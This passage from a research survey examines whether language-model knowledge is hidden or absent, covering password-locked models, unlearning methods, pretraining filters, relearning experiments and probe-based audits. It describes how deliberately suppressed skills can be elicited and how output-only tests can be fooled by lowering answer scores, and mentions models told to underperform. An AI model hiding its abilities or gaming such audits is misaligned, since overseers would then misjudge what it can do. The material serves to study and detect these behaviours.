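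For long answers from models that nobody locked, the best comparison is Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on solutions to mathematics problems written by smaller Qwen2.5 models, which had learned step-by-step reasoning through reinforcement learning. One of the students, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 60.2 per cent on the MATH-500 test before training and 80.2 per cent after reinforcement learning of its own. With weak teachers it scored as follows:

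| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student trained on all the teacher's solutions | Student trained only on solutions with the right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |

After training on all of the smallest teacher's solutions, the student scored almost 20 points higher than its teacher but 8 points lower than before training. It still recovered 41 per cent of the gap by Yuan and colleagues' measure, which works like PGR with the reinforcement-learning score as the ceiling. A score that compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling can therefore look respectable even when training made the student worse. Such harm is hard to see in locked models, because their visible performance is already so low that even mediocre demonstrations improve it.

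Yuan and colleagues report recovering up to 94 per cent of the gains from reinforcement learning. For this student, that figure comes from using only the 1.5B teacher's solutions with the right final answer, and selecting those requires an answer key. Without the selection, the student recovered 58 per cent.

They conclude that a teacher's ability to write well-structured reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy. The student may learn from the teacher to work through a problem in steps, then use its own mathematical knowledge to get those steps right. That would combine teaching and elicitation. A locked model needs less of this teaching because it has already trained on full, high-quality solutions.

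### Locking a model from the start

In the experiments so far, the locked models first learned the skill and then learned to hide it. Jain and colleagues' results on wrappers suggest that such late changes can be shallow, so Greenblatt and colleagues also built models that learned the skill and the lock together. They used very small models, with 18 million parameters, and a task the models could learn from scratch.

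Each problem gives the model four digits and two functions to apply to them in order. In one example, the first function turns 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, and the second turns that into 0 0 7 9. The model has to apply all 32 functions correctly when it has the password, but without it, the model has to treat 16 of them as if they left the digits unchanged.

To recover to the same level, models trained on locked data from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that learned all the functions before learning the lock. Among the models that learned the lock later, those trained on more locking data were also harder to unlock. But every model eventually unlocked, and the number of demonstrations was small overall.

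Locking a model from the start of training is closer to natural latency in one respect, since pretraining shapes what a model knows and what it tends to say together. If the toy result carries over, experiments that add the lock at the end underestimate how much supervision a natural case needs. But even the models locked from the start practised the full skill whenever the password appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li's models never practised answering questions during pretraining, and when there was only one biography per person, later fine-tuning largely failed to make up for that. The factor of two to four is therefore not an estimate for such cases.

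### Breaking a habit or picking out a concept

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned models to judge answers to MMLU questions. Nobody had hidden these models' knowledge. Training on 1,024 correct labels elicited most of what Llama 3 70B knew, but did not reliably elicit what Llama 3 8B knew. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked Mistral-7B needed only a few hundred correct labels on the same benchmark.

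At similar sizes, then, the suppressed ability looks easier to bring out, but the comparison is rough. Mallen and Belrose gave the Llama models a new output layer, which had to be trained on the same labels. The locked model kept its original output layer and, as part of the locking, had already trained on correct answers to other MMLU questions.

Mallen and Belrose also tested how best to combine weak and correct labels. On the language tasks, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on labels from a much smaller model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, and then on correct labels, assuming that a correct label costs ten times as much as a weak one. With a budget that would buy about 65 correct labels, buying only weak ones worked best and gave 70 per cent accuracy. With about four times that budget, the best mixture was still 90 per cent weak labels and gave 77 per cent accuracy. Buying correct labels alone was best only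 with much larger budgets.

Mallen and Belrose could raise accuracy by up to 5 points at the same cost by adding two labeled examples to each prompt. Correct labels mattered a good deal for fine-tuning but hardly at all in the prompt. They think the examples in the prompt make the task more salient, since even a wrongly labeled example can show the model what kind of question it has to answer.

Supervision seems to play a different role in a locked model, which can already answer well but has learned to answer badly when the password is missing. Training only has to undo that learned behavior, which explains why one demonstration can be enough, why it can come from another subject, and why even further training on the weak model's own answers sometimes helps a little. Demonstrations from Llama 7B are less effective because they weaken the model's existing imitation of weak answers but also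 train it to imitate Llama 7B.

With naturally latent knowledge, there may be no such habit to break, but supervision has to pick out the right concept from the many the model has. In Wen and colleagues' poetry task, the right concept was not salient enough, and in Canavan and colleagues' political task, a more salient one displaced it. Weak labels can pick out the right concept only if it fits them better than the other concepts do.

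A supervisor may also have to do both jobs at once. A base model that repeats a common mistake from its training text has something like a habit, though an unintended one. To correct the mistake, a supervisor would have to weaken the model's tendency to repeat what people usually say and show that the task calls for what is true. Its labels will do neither if they contain the same mistake.

Password-locked models mostly test whether supervision can break the habit of answering poorly without the password. Training on the strong half of their data has already connected the task with good answers, so a supervisor has little left to show them about which concept to use. Labels too biased to show a base model which concept to use might still recover part of a password-locked model's ability, as long as they are better than the weak answers it has learned to give.

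## How does a suppressed skill differ from one never taught?

A single demonstration can bring back a locked skill, but this alone doesn't prove that the model still had it, because large pretrained models learn many new things quickly. A fair test needs a second model that is just as capable in general but never learned the skill. Marosi and Antal trained such models in November 2026, many of them on chess, and compared them with models that had learned the skill and lost it.

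### Withholding a skill

The chess models read games as lists of moves and predict the next one. The withheld skill is king safety. A player whose king is in check (under attack) must end the attack by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking its path. The king is in check in about 7 per cent of positions.

Marosi and Antal withhold the skill by target thinning. In ordinary training, every token in the text is a target, meaning that the loss penalises the model for predicting it badly. Target thinning removes that penalty for a chosen share of the skill's targets but leaves the text unchanged. A model trained with none of the king-safety targets still reads every reply to a check, but it is never trained to predict one.

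The models may also differ in how well they predict chess in general. Marosi and Antal therefore compare them at the same background loss, which is the average prediction error on held-out positions outside the withheld ones. At a given background loss, the effect of thinning on chess models follows a simple rule:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here f is the share of the skill's targets that training keeps, and the odds are the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king under attack. If the odds are 9 to 1 for a fully trained model and 1 to 1 for a never-taught one, a model trained with f = 0.1 should have odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 to 1. Legal replies would then get about 64 per cent of the combined probability of the two kinds of move.

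The never-taught model's odds are above zero because it learns part of the skill from the rest of the data. But as background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, its odds grew only 1.5-fold while the fully trained model's grew fivefold, so the gap between them widened.

To measure the relearning cost, Marosi and Antal return the withheld targets:

1. They take a checkpoint of a model that lacks the skill.
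2. They run 50 preparatory steps without the withheld targets, to rebuild settings that the training algorithm needs.
3. They put the targets back and train until the model gives legal replies to check a total probability of 0.6.
4. They divide the number of tokens used in step 3 by the number that a model of the same size needs to reach 0.6 from random weights.

They call this the acquisition cost, because a never-taught model has nothing to relearn. For the never-taught chess models with the lowest background loss, it was between 0.1 and 0.8 per cent, or between 3 and 7.5 per cent counting the preparatory steps. Even a model never taught the skill can therefore learn it with a small fraction of the usual data.

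### A lost skill returns faster

Marosi and Antal then removed king safety from fully trained chess models in four ways. For two of them, they continued training without the king-safety targets, for either 8 million or 64 million tokens. For the other two, they used gradient ascent and representation misdirection (RMU). They matched each resulting model with a never-taught model of the same size and nearly the same background loss.

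A model that has lost a skill may still show some of it, which would give it a head start over a model that was never taught the skill. To allow for this, the count of the never-taught model's tokens began only once it had reached the other model's starting score. It still needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the required level. Half of the models that had lost the skill were already at that level when the targets returned and could not be included, so the ratio probably understates the difference.

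The contrast was even clearer when only a tenth of the targets returned. The never-taught models reached the level in 5 of 13 cases, while the others reached it in 51 of 52.

Models unlearned by gradient ascent recovered within 12 steps of resumed ordinary training, even without the withheld targets. Legal replies again made up 81 to 91 per cent of the probability shared between legal and king-endangering moves. In the never-taught models, this share changed by less than 3 percentage points. Ordinary chess training apparently undid the suppression, but it could not quickly teach a skill the model had never learned.

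In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), Doshi and Stickland tested two unlearning methods, including RMU, and found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance. An unlearned model that improves after training on weak labels might therefore have improved with almost any data, so tests of weak supervision that use such models need a control with labels irrelevant to the hidden skill.

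The size of the advantage varied between skills. Marosi and Antal also trained models on SMILES strings, which write molecules as text and use the same digit to mark where a ring opens and closes. Models that had never been trained to close rings needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had lost it needed to recover it. The models that had lost it recovered within one to three steps, so these ratios are accurate only to within a factor of about 1.5.

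For subject–verb agreement in English, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7. The skill had not been fully removed, since models that had supposedly lost it still preferred the right verb form 61 to 74 per cent of the time, while never-taught models were at chance. A never-taught model that had caught up with that starting score had presumably learned much of what it needed, which would leave little difference to measure.

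Suppressed skills don't always recover without the withheld targets. Models made to unlearn ring closing with RMU were still almost unable to close rings after 240 further training steps without the relevant targets, but they relearned quickly once the targets returned. Failure to recover on unrelated data therefore doesn't prove that a skill is gone.

### What a never-taught model already has

Under target thinning, a model still reads replies to check, so it might learn something from them indirectly. To rule this out, Marosi and Antal trained other chess models only on games without any checks. They then showed each model the first check of an unfamiliar game and looked at how it ranked the legal replies.

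The player's chosen reply ranked first in 65 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for fully trained models. Choosing at random would have matched it 29 per cent of the time, and ranking moves by how common they are would have matched it about 40 per cent of the time.

The models' rankings also depended on the board position. In one test, the same two moves appeared on two boards, and each move was legal on only one of them. A ranking that ignored the board would be the same both times, so it could not be right on both. The smallest model, with 9.7 million parameters, ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 65 per cent of pairs, and the largest, with 163 million, did so in 78 per cent. Fully trained models did so in 93 to 97 per cent.

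These models had apparently learned much of how to reply well to check from games without any checks. Players also avoid moving their king onto an attacked square when not in check, which teaches a closely related rule. When Marosi and Antal removed the training signal for such positions as well, the rest of the data contributed an estimated 63 per cent less to the skill. Removing similar or smaller shares of random positions reduced that contribution by 33 and 19 per cent.

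Models trained only on games without a check did not learn that a check takes priority over everything else. They put about half of their total probability on legal replies to a check, compared with 85 to 91 per cent for fully trained models. A model trained by target thinning had the same weakness and put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check.

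When the targets returned to that model, the first million tokens shifted about a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check, but did not change its ranking of the legal replies. This suggests that the same few steps of training involved both teaching and elicitation, because learning that it had to answer the check brought out the model's existing sense of which answers were good.

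### Is the saving specific to the skill?

A trained model might learn any new rule faster than a model with random weights. Marosi and Antal tested this with a permuted rule. They swapped the names of the moves in a fixed way, so every legal reply to a check had a different, meaningless label. Models starting from random weights needed almost the same amount of data to learn the true rule and the permuted one.

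From the never-taught checkpoints, however, the permuted rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn as the true one. At its latest checkpoint, a 9.7-million-parameter model learned the true rule with about 0.8 per cent of the tokens needed from random weights. The permuted rule took about 10 per cent, nearly 13 times as many. General training had therefore reduced the tokens needed for even a meaningless rule by a factor of about ten, and what the model had learned about chess reduced the tokens needed for the true rule by a further factor of about 13.

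The change to the network was small in either case. In a chess model with 64 million parameters, learning the skill changed the weights by only about 1.5 per cent of their overall size. Adding this change to later checkpoints of the same model, without further training, also raised the probability of legal replies to about 0.6, but adding it to a model trained from different random weights had no effect.

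Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning can hide a skill with a small, easily reversed change. The chess results show that a small change can also complete a skill the model had only partly learned. The size of the change needed to produce good performance is therefore not enough to tell elicitation from teaching.

A model's score on the withheld skill was also a poor guide to its relearning cost. Among never-taught models that all scored close to the minimum, the score put pairs of them in the right order of cost only 53 per cent of the time. A much better predictor was how well a fully trained model with the same background loss performed, which was right 85 per cent of the time. Marosi and Antal measure how far that model is above the target level in log odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) and call this distance the surplus. Across chess, SMILES and web text, the cost was roughly:

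relearning cost = 0.3 × 10^(−surplus)

If the target level is 60 per cent and a fully trained model with the same background loss scores 80 per cent, the surplus is about 1, and the never-taught model should need about 3 per cent of the usual tokens. For SMILES alone, the training needed fell more slowly, about fourfold for each unit of surplus. Two models could both fail a test completely, yet one might need ten times as much training as the other to pass it.

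### Capitals and Rust in a larger model

Marosi and Antal repeated the experiment on language models with 7 billion parameters, withholding the targets that name a country's capital. They returned these targets at six points in training and measured how much data the models needed to give the right capital a probability of 0.2 among 102 possible answers:

| Training steps before the targets returned | First model's relearning cost | Second model's relearning cost |
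|---|---|---|
| 5,793 | 15% | 22% |
| 8,192 | 11% | 12% |
| 12,817 | 1.8% | 1.1% |

When the targets returned earlier than this, neither model reached the level in the time allowed. Learning false capitals, with each country given another country's, took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true ones when training started from the last checkpoint, but only 1.3 times as many from random weights. The first model had therefore learned something about the true capitals, even though training had never rewarded it for naming them. But its training text included the sentences that state them, so this did not test facts missing from the text.

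In another experiment, they filtered out 97 per cent of the training documents about the programming language Rust. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for an unfiltered model. When training resumed on unfiltered text, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1 per cent of the tokens that the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy.

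The filtered model had already seen some Rust, though. Including those earlier tokens, it needed 28 per cent as much Rust text as the unfiltered model. Its ability to write working code returned more slowly. No more than 20 per cent of its programs compiled until it had read more than 100 million tokens. After 500 million, 37 per cent compiled, compared with 41 per cent for the unfiltered model.

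### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Fast relearning is hard to interpret without comparison to a model that was never taught the skill, and training one from scratch is too expensive for most large models. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a test that largely avoids this problem. It starts from a strict definition, under which information about a fact is gone only if the model's weights would be the same had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had forgotten the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training.

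Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger split the forgotten facts into two groups, T and V. They choose facts that give no help in guessing one another, retrain the unlearned model on T, and test it on V:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V) / (original model's accuracy on V)

They first retrain both models on T. Since T doesn't contain the answers to V, any facts in V that come back must already have been in the weights.

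The tests on Llama 3 8B covered three methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other data, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The recovery rate for facts and subjects from pretraining was at least 88 per cent for every method.

Deeb and Roger got different results for information they had added themselves. They fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people, then tried to make it forget those years. RMU again left most of this information recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35 per cent for the other two methods. After the same retraining, a model that had never learned the birth years got at most 31.2 per cent right, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove.

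Researchers who teach a model invented facts in order to hide them may therefore erase them instead. One solution is to freeze the layers that store the facts. Deeb and Roger taught the birth years to the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on some of the people brought it back to 83 per cent on the others. Kaleem's anchors use the same principle.

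Deeb and Roger's test works when a single obstacle blocks access to many facts, because retraining on some of the facts then weakens the obstacle for all of them. They acknowledge that the test could fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network.

Training on one part of a skill improves the other parts much less if the model was never taught the skill than if the skill was suppressed. Marosi and Antal took the smallest chess model trained on games without a check and trained it on 3,072 correct replies to checks by a knight. A knight's check cannot be blocked, so the player has to move the king or capture the knight. The probability of a legal reply to such checks rose from 57 to 90 per cent. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 39 to 35 per cent, and training on the same number of ordinary moves caused the same drop. When Greenblatt and colleagues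 trained a locked mathematics model only on algebra, however, it recovered just as well on geometry. The chess result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that recovery spreads much less when the model still has to learn each part of the skill than when training removes a shared obstacle.

### Models that behave alike

A suppressed model and a never-taught one may differ in their outputs in ways that a test score misses, and these differences might explain why one learns faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, removed this possibility by making the outputs almost identical. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the first to copy the second's output probabilities on text in both languages.

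A model that had learned Korean and then copied a model that had not relearned the language much faster than a model that had never known it. The copying had changed the first model's behavior without erasing everything it had learned. The result was the same for models that had learned multiplication and division and then copied a model that had not.

Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random weights to copy the English-only model. This copy then learned Korean at about the same rate as the English-only model. The two copies behaved almost identically, so the difference in speed must have come from their starting weights.

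This suggests a way to make unlearning more thorough. Lee and colleagues first unlearn a skill in the usual way, then partly scramble the weights and train the damaged model to copy the outputs it gave before the damage:

scrambled weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

A larger α destroys more of the old weights, and β sets the amount of noise. Copying restores the skills that the unlearned model still shows, but mostly not the hidden one. With a high α, the model relearned the hidden skill about as slowly as one trained from scratch on filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80 per cent as much compute as that training. A lower α used less compute but gave less protection.

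Researchers could also use such models to study latent knowledge. By varying α, they could produce a series of models that behave alike but retain different amounts of a skill, then measure how much must remain for a given test to detect it.

Unlearned models do not always relearn faster than never-taught ones. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) made image models forget certain kinds of picture and compared them with models retrained without those pictures. An unlearned model of celebrity faces learned the missing kind faster than the retrained model, but an unlearned model of handwritten digits learned it more slowly. Mandal and Gottwald take the slower relearning as a sign that the model had truly forgotten. However, it also shows that the model had not simply returned to the never-taught state. Unlearning may have made the pictures harder to learn than they are for a model that never saw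 them.

### How long do filtered models resist retraining?

Developers can also keep a model from learning something by removing it from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data without documents about certain hazardous areas of biology. The filtered models did much worse on questions about these subjects than an unfiltered model. They also resisted retraining on such material for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. These results seem at first to contradict Marosi and Antal's.

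O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's activations on the unwanted subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. This matches the chess results, in which ordinary training restored a skill removed by gradient ascent but not one the model had never been taught.

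The filtered models could still answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, this doesn't mean the models possessed the facts, because the prompt supplied them. But the models clearly had the reading and reasoning skills to use those facts.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering worked better as the models grew. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. But larger models needed less retraining on medical text, as a share of their original training data, to catch up. According to Marosi and Antal, this share was below 0.2 per cent.

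The two trends are compatible. As a model that was never taught a skill improves in general, it falls further behind a fully trained model on that skill, but it also gains more of what it needs to learn the skill quickly.

It is harder to explain why O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million tokens of retraining. Marosi and Antal note that this was only 0.055 per cent of the models' pretraining data, while their own Rust model was retrained on up to 13 per cent as many tokens as it had first trained on. But that first training used fewer than 4 billion tokens, so 13 per cent was about 500 million, not much more than 300 million. Only about 0.2 per cent of those tokens were Rust. The model closed half of the gap after training on roughly 21,000 new Rust tokens, whereas all 300 million of O'Brien and colleagues' tokens were on the subject they had filtered out.

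The difference may come from what the studies measured. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text, and Marosi and Antal did the same for Rust terms. General knowledge helps with both, because medical writing shares much of its grammar with other English, and Rust has a lot in common with other programming languages. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. If a model can't guess a fact from what it already knows, the retraining data has to supply it, and even a lot of text on the subject may not mention it. Researchers could test this explanation by retraining one filtered model and measuring both text prediction and factual recall.

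It also matters how much of the withheld material a model has read. Rathi and Radford compared three kinds of filtering with RMU in their largest models. The RMU model began with a much higher error on medical text than any of the filtered models, but it caught up with the least data:

| How the model lost or never gained medical knowledge | Retraining data needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU, after normal pretraining | 1 |
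| Removing whole medical documents | 1.5 |
| Keeping medical tokens in the text but not training the model to predict them | 3 |
| Replacing medical tokens with a blank marker | 13 |

Reading medical words without learning to predict them reduced the training needed later by a factor of about four. Removing whole documents hindered later learning the least of the three methods, probably because many medical passages remained in documents that were mainly about something else.

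### Which is the better stand-in?

A suppressed model is probably the better stand-in when a fully learned skill competes with a habit of answering wrongly. The model that answers "Sydney" but sets its news stories in Canberra is an example, because training mainly has to weaken the mistake.

In many other cases, a never-taught model may be closer to naturally latent knowledge. The chess models trained on games without a check had learned to tell good replies from bad ones, but they often failed to use this ability, and nobody had trained them to hide it. That fits the definition, although the models lacked another part of the skill. In this way, they resemble the partly prepared student in Awano and Suzuki's theory.

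A model that was never taught a skill probably exaggerates the problem, however, because pretraining data usually contains at least a few examples of the skill, and even a few make a large difference. Chess models that had kept 3 per cent of their king-safety targets later needed only a quarter as much training as models that had kept none. A partly taught model may be the best stand-in for one that rarely saw the skill in pretraining.

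None of these models represents every natural case. When Allen-Zhu and Li's models had memorised only one biography per person, fine-tuning on questions about some people barely helped them answer questions about the others. Deeb and Roger's test uses the same design, so it would wrongly suggest that these facts were missing.

The choice of stand-in matters most when a supervisor can judge only some of the cases. Training a locked model on correct answers to easy problems can restore its performance on hard ones. But the chess model that learned to answer knight checks got no better at positions that required a block. If natural latent knowledge behaves more like the chess model's, a supervisor who can label only the easy cases may leave much of the model's ability on the hard ones unused, even if every label is correct.

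## Can internal tests tell hidden knowledge from missing knowledge?

Retraining can show that a model still has a skill, but it also changes the model. Probes and similar tests leave the model unchanged, and researchers often take a chance-level result to mean that the knowledge is gone. Checking that inference requires running the tests on models whose contents are already known, as Kaleem did in November 2026.

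### Three anchors

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each one a birth city from a list of 12. The experiments use two small language models, GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters and Qwen3-0.6B with 596 million. The anchors differ in what happened to the facts about 48 of these people:

- The present model learned the facts and names essentially all the cities correctly.
- The absent model never saw these facts, but it started from the same pretrained weights and made as many passes through its training data. It names 2 to 6 per cent of their cities, and guessing would give about 8.
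- The suppressed model is a copy of the present one in which Kaleem unlearned the 48 facts with NPO while the lower layers stayed frozen.

Another 48 people serve as controls, and none of the anchors learned anything about them.

Freezing the lower layers guarantees that any facts they already held survive, because changes to later layers don't affect their activations. In one version of GPT-2, only the last of the 12 layers could change, so for any prompt the first 11 produce exactly the same activations as in the present model. If a probe can read the city from those layers in the present model, it can also read it in the suppressed one, however rarely the suppressed model gives the right answer. In these models, the city was readable before the layers that changed, so the guarantee covers it.

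Unlearning usually damages a model as well as making it forget, so it would be misleading to compare one that has barely begun to forget with one that is badly damaged. Kaleem therefore compares models at a matched operating point. This is the earliest point in training at which a model meets three conditions:

1. It gets no more than 15 per cent of the forgotten facts right.
2. On the facts it should keep, it is at least 80 per cent as accurate as the present model.
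3. Its perplexity on ordinary sentences, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is at most 1.2 times the present model's.

Each test gives every forgotten person a score, such as how often a probe picks the right city. Kaleem compares these scores with the never-taught model's using AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Here it is the chance that a person picked at random from one model scores higher than a person picked at random from the never-taught model. A value of 0.5 means the test can't tell the two models apart. A second measure shows how far a model lies between the never-taught model and a reference anchor, usually the present model:

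position = (model's mean score − never-taught mean) / (reference mean − never-taught mean)

Suppose a test scores three people at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.06 in an unlearned model, and at 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04 in the never-taught one. The unlearned model's score is higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. The means are 0.32 and 0.09. If the reference mean is 0.90, the position is (0.32 − 0.09)/(0.90 − 0.09), or 0.28. The test distinguishes the models fairly reliably, even though the unlearned model is much closer to the never-taught one than to the reference.

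### Which tests recognise the suppressed models?

The models' answers don't help distinguish suppressed models from never-taught ones. The AUROC between the two was only 0.51 to 0.58, whether Kaleem used the original questions or new wordings. Never-taught models trained with different random seeds differed from one another by about as much.

Three other tests did separate hidden from missing knowledge, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 1.00. One was a linear probe that predicts a person's city from the activations. Kaleem scored each person only with probes trained on other people, so a probe could not learn that person's city from its training labels.

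Another test was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to the activations at a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. It needs no extra training. In the suppressed models, the right city had a high probability in the middle of the network, and its probability dropped only in the layers that Kaleem had allowed to change.

The third test was relearning. As in Deeb and Roger's test, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half. As a control, Kaleem also fine-tuned each model on people it had never learned about, to account for improvement from further training in general.

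All three signals come mainly from stored knowledge. The probe and the lens detect knowledge that reaches the activations when the model processes the question, while relearning can also draw on knowledge in the weights that doesn't reach them. The lens also gives evidence of the suppression, because an answer that is strong in the middle layers and disappears near the output suggests that something late in the network is blocking it.

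However, the probe and the lens had an advantage in this trial because they can read layers that Kaleem kept identical to the present model's. At those layers, they were bound to find whatever they find in the present model. The probe's result at the last layer is more informative, because that layer had changed and the probe still worked, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89. The trial shows that these tests can detect facts hidden near the output, but not that they would detect facts hidden in some other way.

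### When probes and relearning give opposite results

Kaleem then applied the tests to models that NPO and RMU had unlearned without frozen layers. RMU works by disrupting the activations on the forgotten subject. The table gives each test's AUROC against the never-taught model:

| Test | Suppressed anchors | NPO on GPT-2 | NPO on Qwen3 | RMU on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
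| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The facts look almost or entirely gone when measured with probes, but relearning suggests they are still there, since the models recovered facts about people who were not in the retraining data. The contrast is very clear for RMU, where the probe performs at chance but relearning is as strong as in the suppressed anchors.

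The evidence for NPO is weaker, especially on Qwen3, where the two tests have nearly the same AUROC. Kaleem's case there rests on the position measure, which places the NPO models at 0.01 to 0.11 with a probe three quarters of the way through the network, but at 0.70 to 0.84 with relearning. A modest relearning AUROC can still mean that much of the knowledge remains, because the test is noisy and even the suppressed models, which certainly hold the facts, reach only 0.65 to 0.80. But Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so we don't know how much its results vary by chance. The position measure is also unstable for relearning, because the present and absent anchors sometimes score almost the same on that test.

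Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to the ones that stored the facts, even when a linear probe can no longer detect those facts in the activations. That would also fit the chess models, which relearned a lost skill faster than other models learned it for the first time. Chance-level probe accuracy is therefore not enough to show that unlearning has worked.

A more powerful probe might find knowledge that a linear probe misses. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained small decoders to generate the forgotten text from an unlearned model's activations. The decoders recovered much of the text in held-out examples, even from models that failed multiple-choice questions about the same material. However, each decoder started as a copy of the model's output stage and was trained on forgotten material, so this test is somewhere between probing and relearning.

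The anchors are also limited because the models are tiny by current standards, the facts are invented, and each answer is a single token. Freezing the lower layers reproduces only one way of hiding a fact. Some unlearning methods also failed to reach the matched operating point. On Qwen3, Kaleem had to relax the perplexity limit to 1.35 for NPO after seeing the first results, and RMU only just met the original limit. On GPT-2, RMU never reached the matched point, and only two of three NPO runs did.

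### Answers pushed too far down

One test flagged every unlearned model in Kaleem's study, whether or not its lower layers were frozen. It compares the log-probability of the forgotten answer with its log-probability in the never-taught model. On GPT-2 the averages were as follows:

| Model | Mean log-probability of the right city |
|---|---|
| Never taught | −9 nats |
| Suppressed, only the last layer changed | −46 nats |
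| Suppressed, last three layers changed | −28 nats |
| NPO, two runs | −33 and −36 nats |

The never-taught model gives the right city a probability of about one in 8,000, because nothing in its training favors that city. At −28 nats, the probability is less than one in a trillion. Simply forgetting the fact would not explain a probability so far below the never-taught model's, so this is over-suppression.

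General damage accounts for some of the drop. In the GPT-2 model with only its last layer changed, scores for the control people's cities fell by 14 nats, although the model had never learned those cities. Scores for the forgotten cities fell by 23 nats more. For RMU on Qwen3, the total drop was only about 8 nats, but nearly all of it was specific to the forgotten people.

Forensic psychologists use a similar idea to catch people who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to a set of two-choice questions should get about half of them right. Someone who gets far fewer right must know the answers and be avoiding them.

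The same conclusion does not follow for an unlearned model, because the unlearning data identified which answers to avoid. If developers ran NPO against a city that a model had never learned, the city's probability would presumably fall too. Over-suppression therefore shows that training lowered the probability of a particular answer, but not that the model still holds the fact in any other form. We would not expect over-suppression in password-locked models or in naturally latent knowledge, because neither involves penalising the right answer. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

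Kaleem cites *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) as finding the same effect, but the paper's main result suggests the opposite. Yang and Yeung taught small models invented facts, made them forget some, and compared them with models retrained without those facts. Some unlearned models closely matched the retrained ones on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, though, their loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than the retrained models' loss, which makes the right answer roughly 17 times more probable. These unlearned models had kept some of the knowledge, and the signal came from that stored knowledge.

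They also report, closer to Kaleem's result, that models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO often overshot, making the forgotten answers much less probable than in the retrained model.

Yang and Yeung also show how to defeat output-only tests. They took models that still knew the facts and subtracted a fixed amount from the raw score of each answer meant to be forgotten, before the model converted scores to probabilities. In 12 of 45 cases, this happened to bring the answers close enough to the level of a model never taught the facts to pass every output test they had. The knowledge was untouched, and they expect relearning would have revealed it at once. A model that shows no over-suppression may therefore still have the knowledge.

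Their comparison also shows roughly how precise a never-taught reference can be. When they repeated the retraining, the loss on individual facts typically differed by up to about 0.9 nats. That is small compared with the gaps Kaleem found, but it would matter if the suppression were gentler. For most large models, no such reference exists.

Suppression can leave other traces. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) found that simple classifiers can distinguish unlearned models from the originals by their outputs, and almost perfectly by their activations. These classifiers help auditors because they detect the alteration, but they don't help find naturally latent knowledge.

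Kaleem also tested a rule meant to tell targeted forgetting from general damage. It accepts a change as targeted if the activations for forgotten people moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. The rule failed on cases with known answers. On GPT-2 it rejected a mathematical procedure that provably removes all linear information about the city, with ratios of 1.08 to 1.40. On Qwen3 it accepted a suppressed model with a ratio of 1.60, even though 27 of its 28 layers had not changed. The ratio measures how far activations move, which doesn't determine how much information they lose.

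### When does knowledge count as erased?

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion about unlearning. The test borrows from a police technique, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto's version uses multiple-choice questions and has four steps:

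1. Take questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything.
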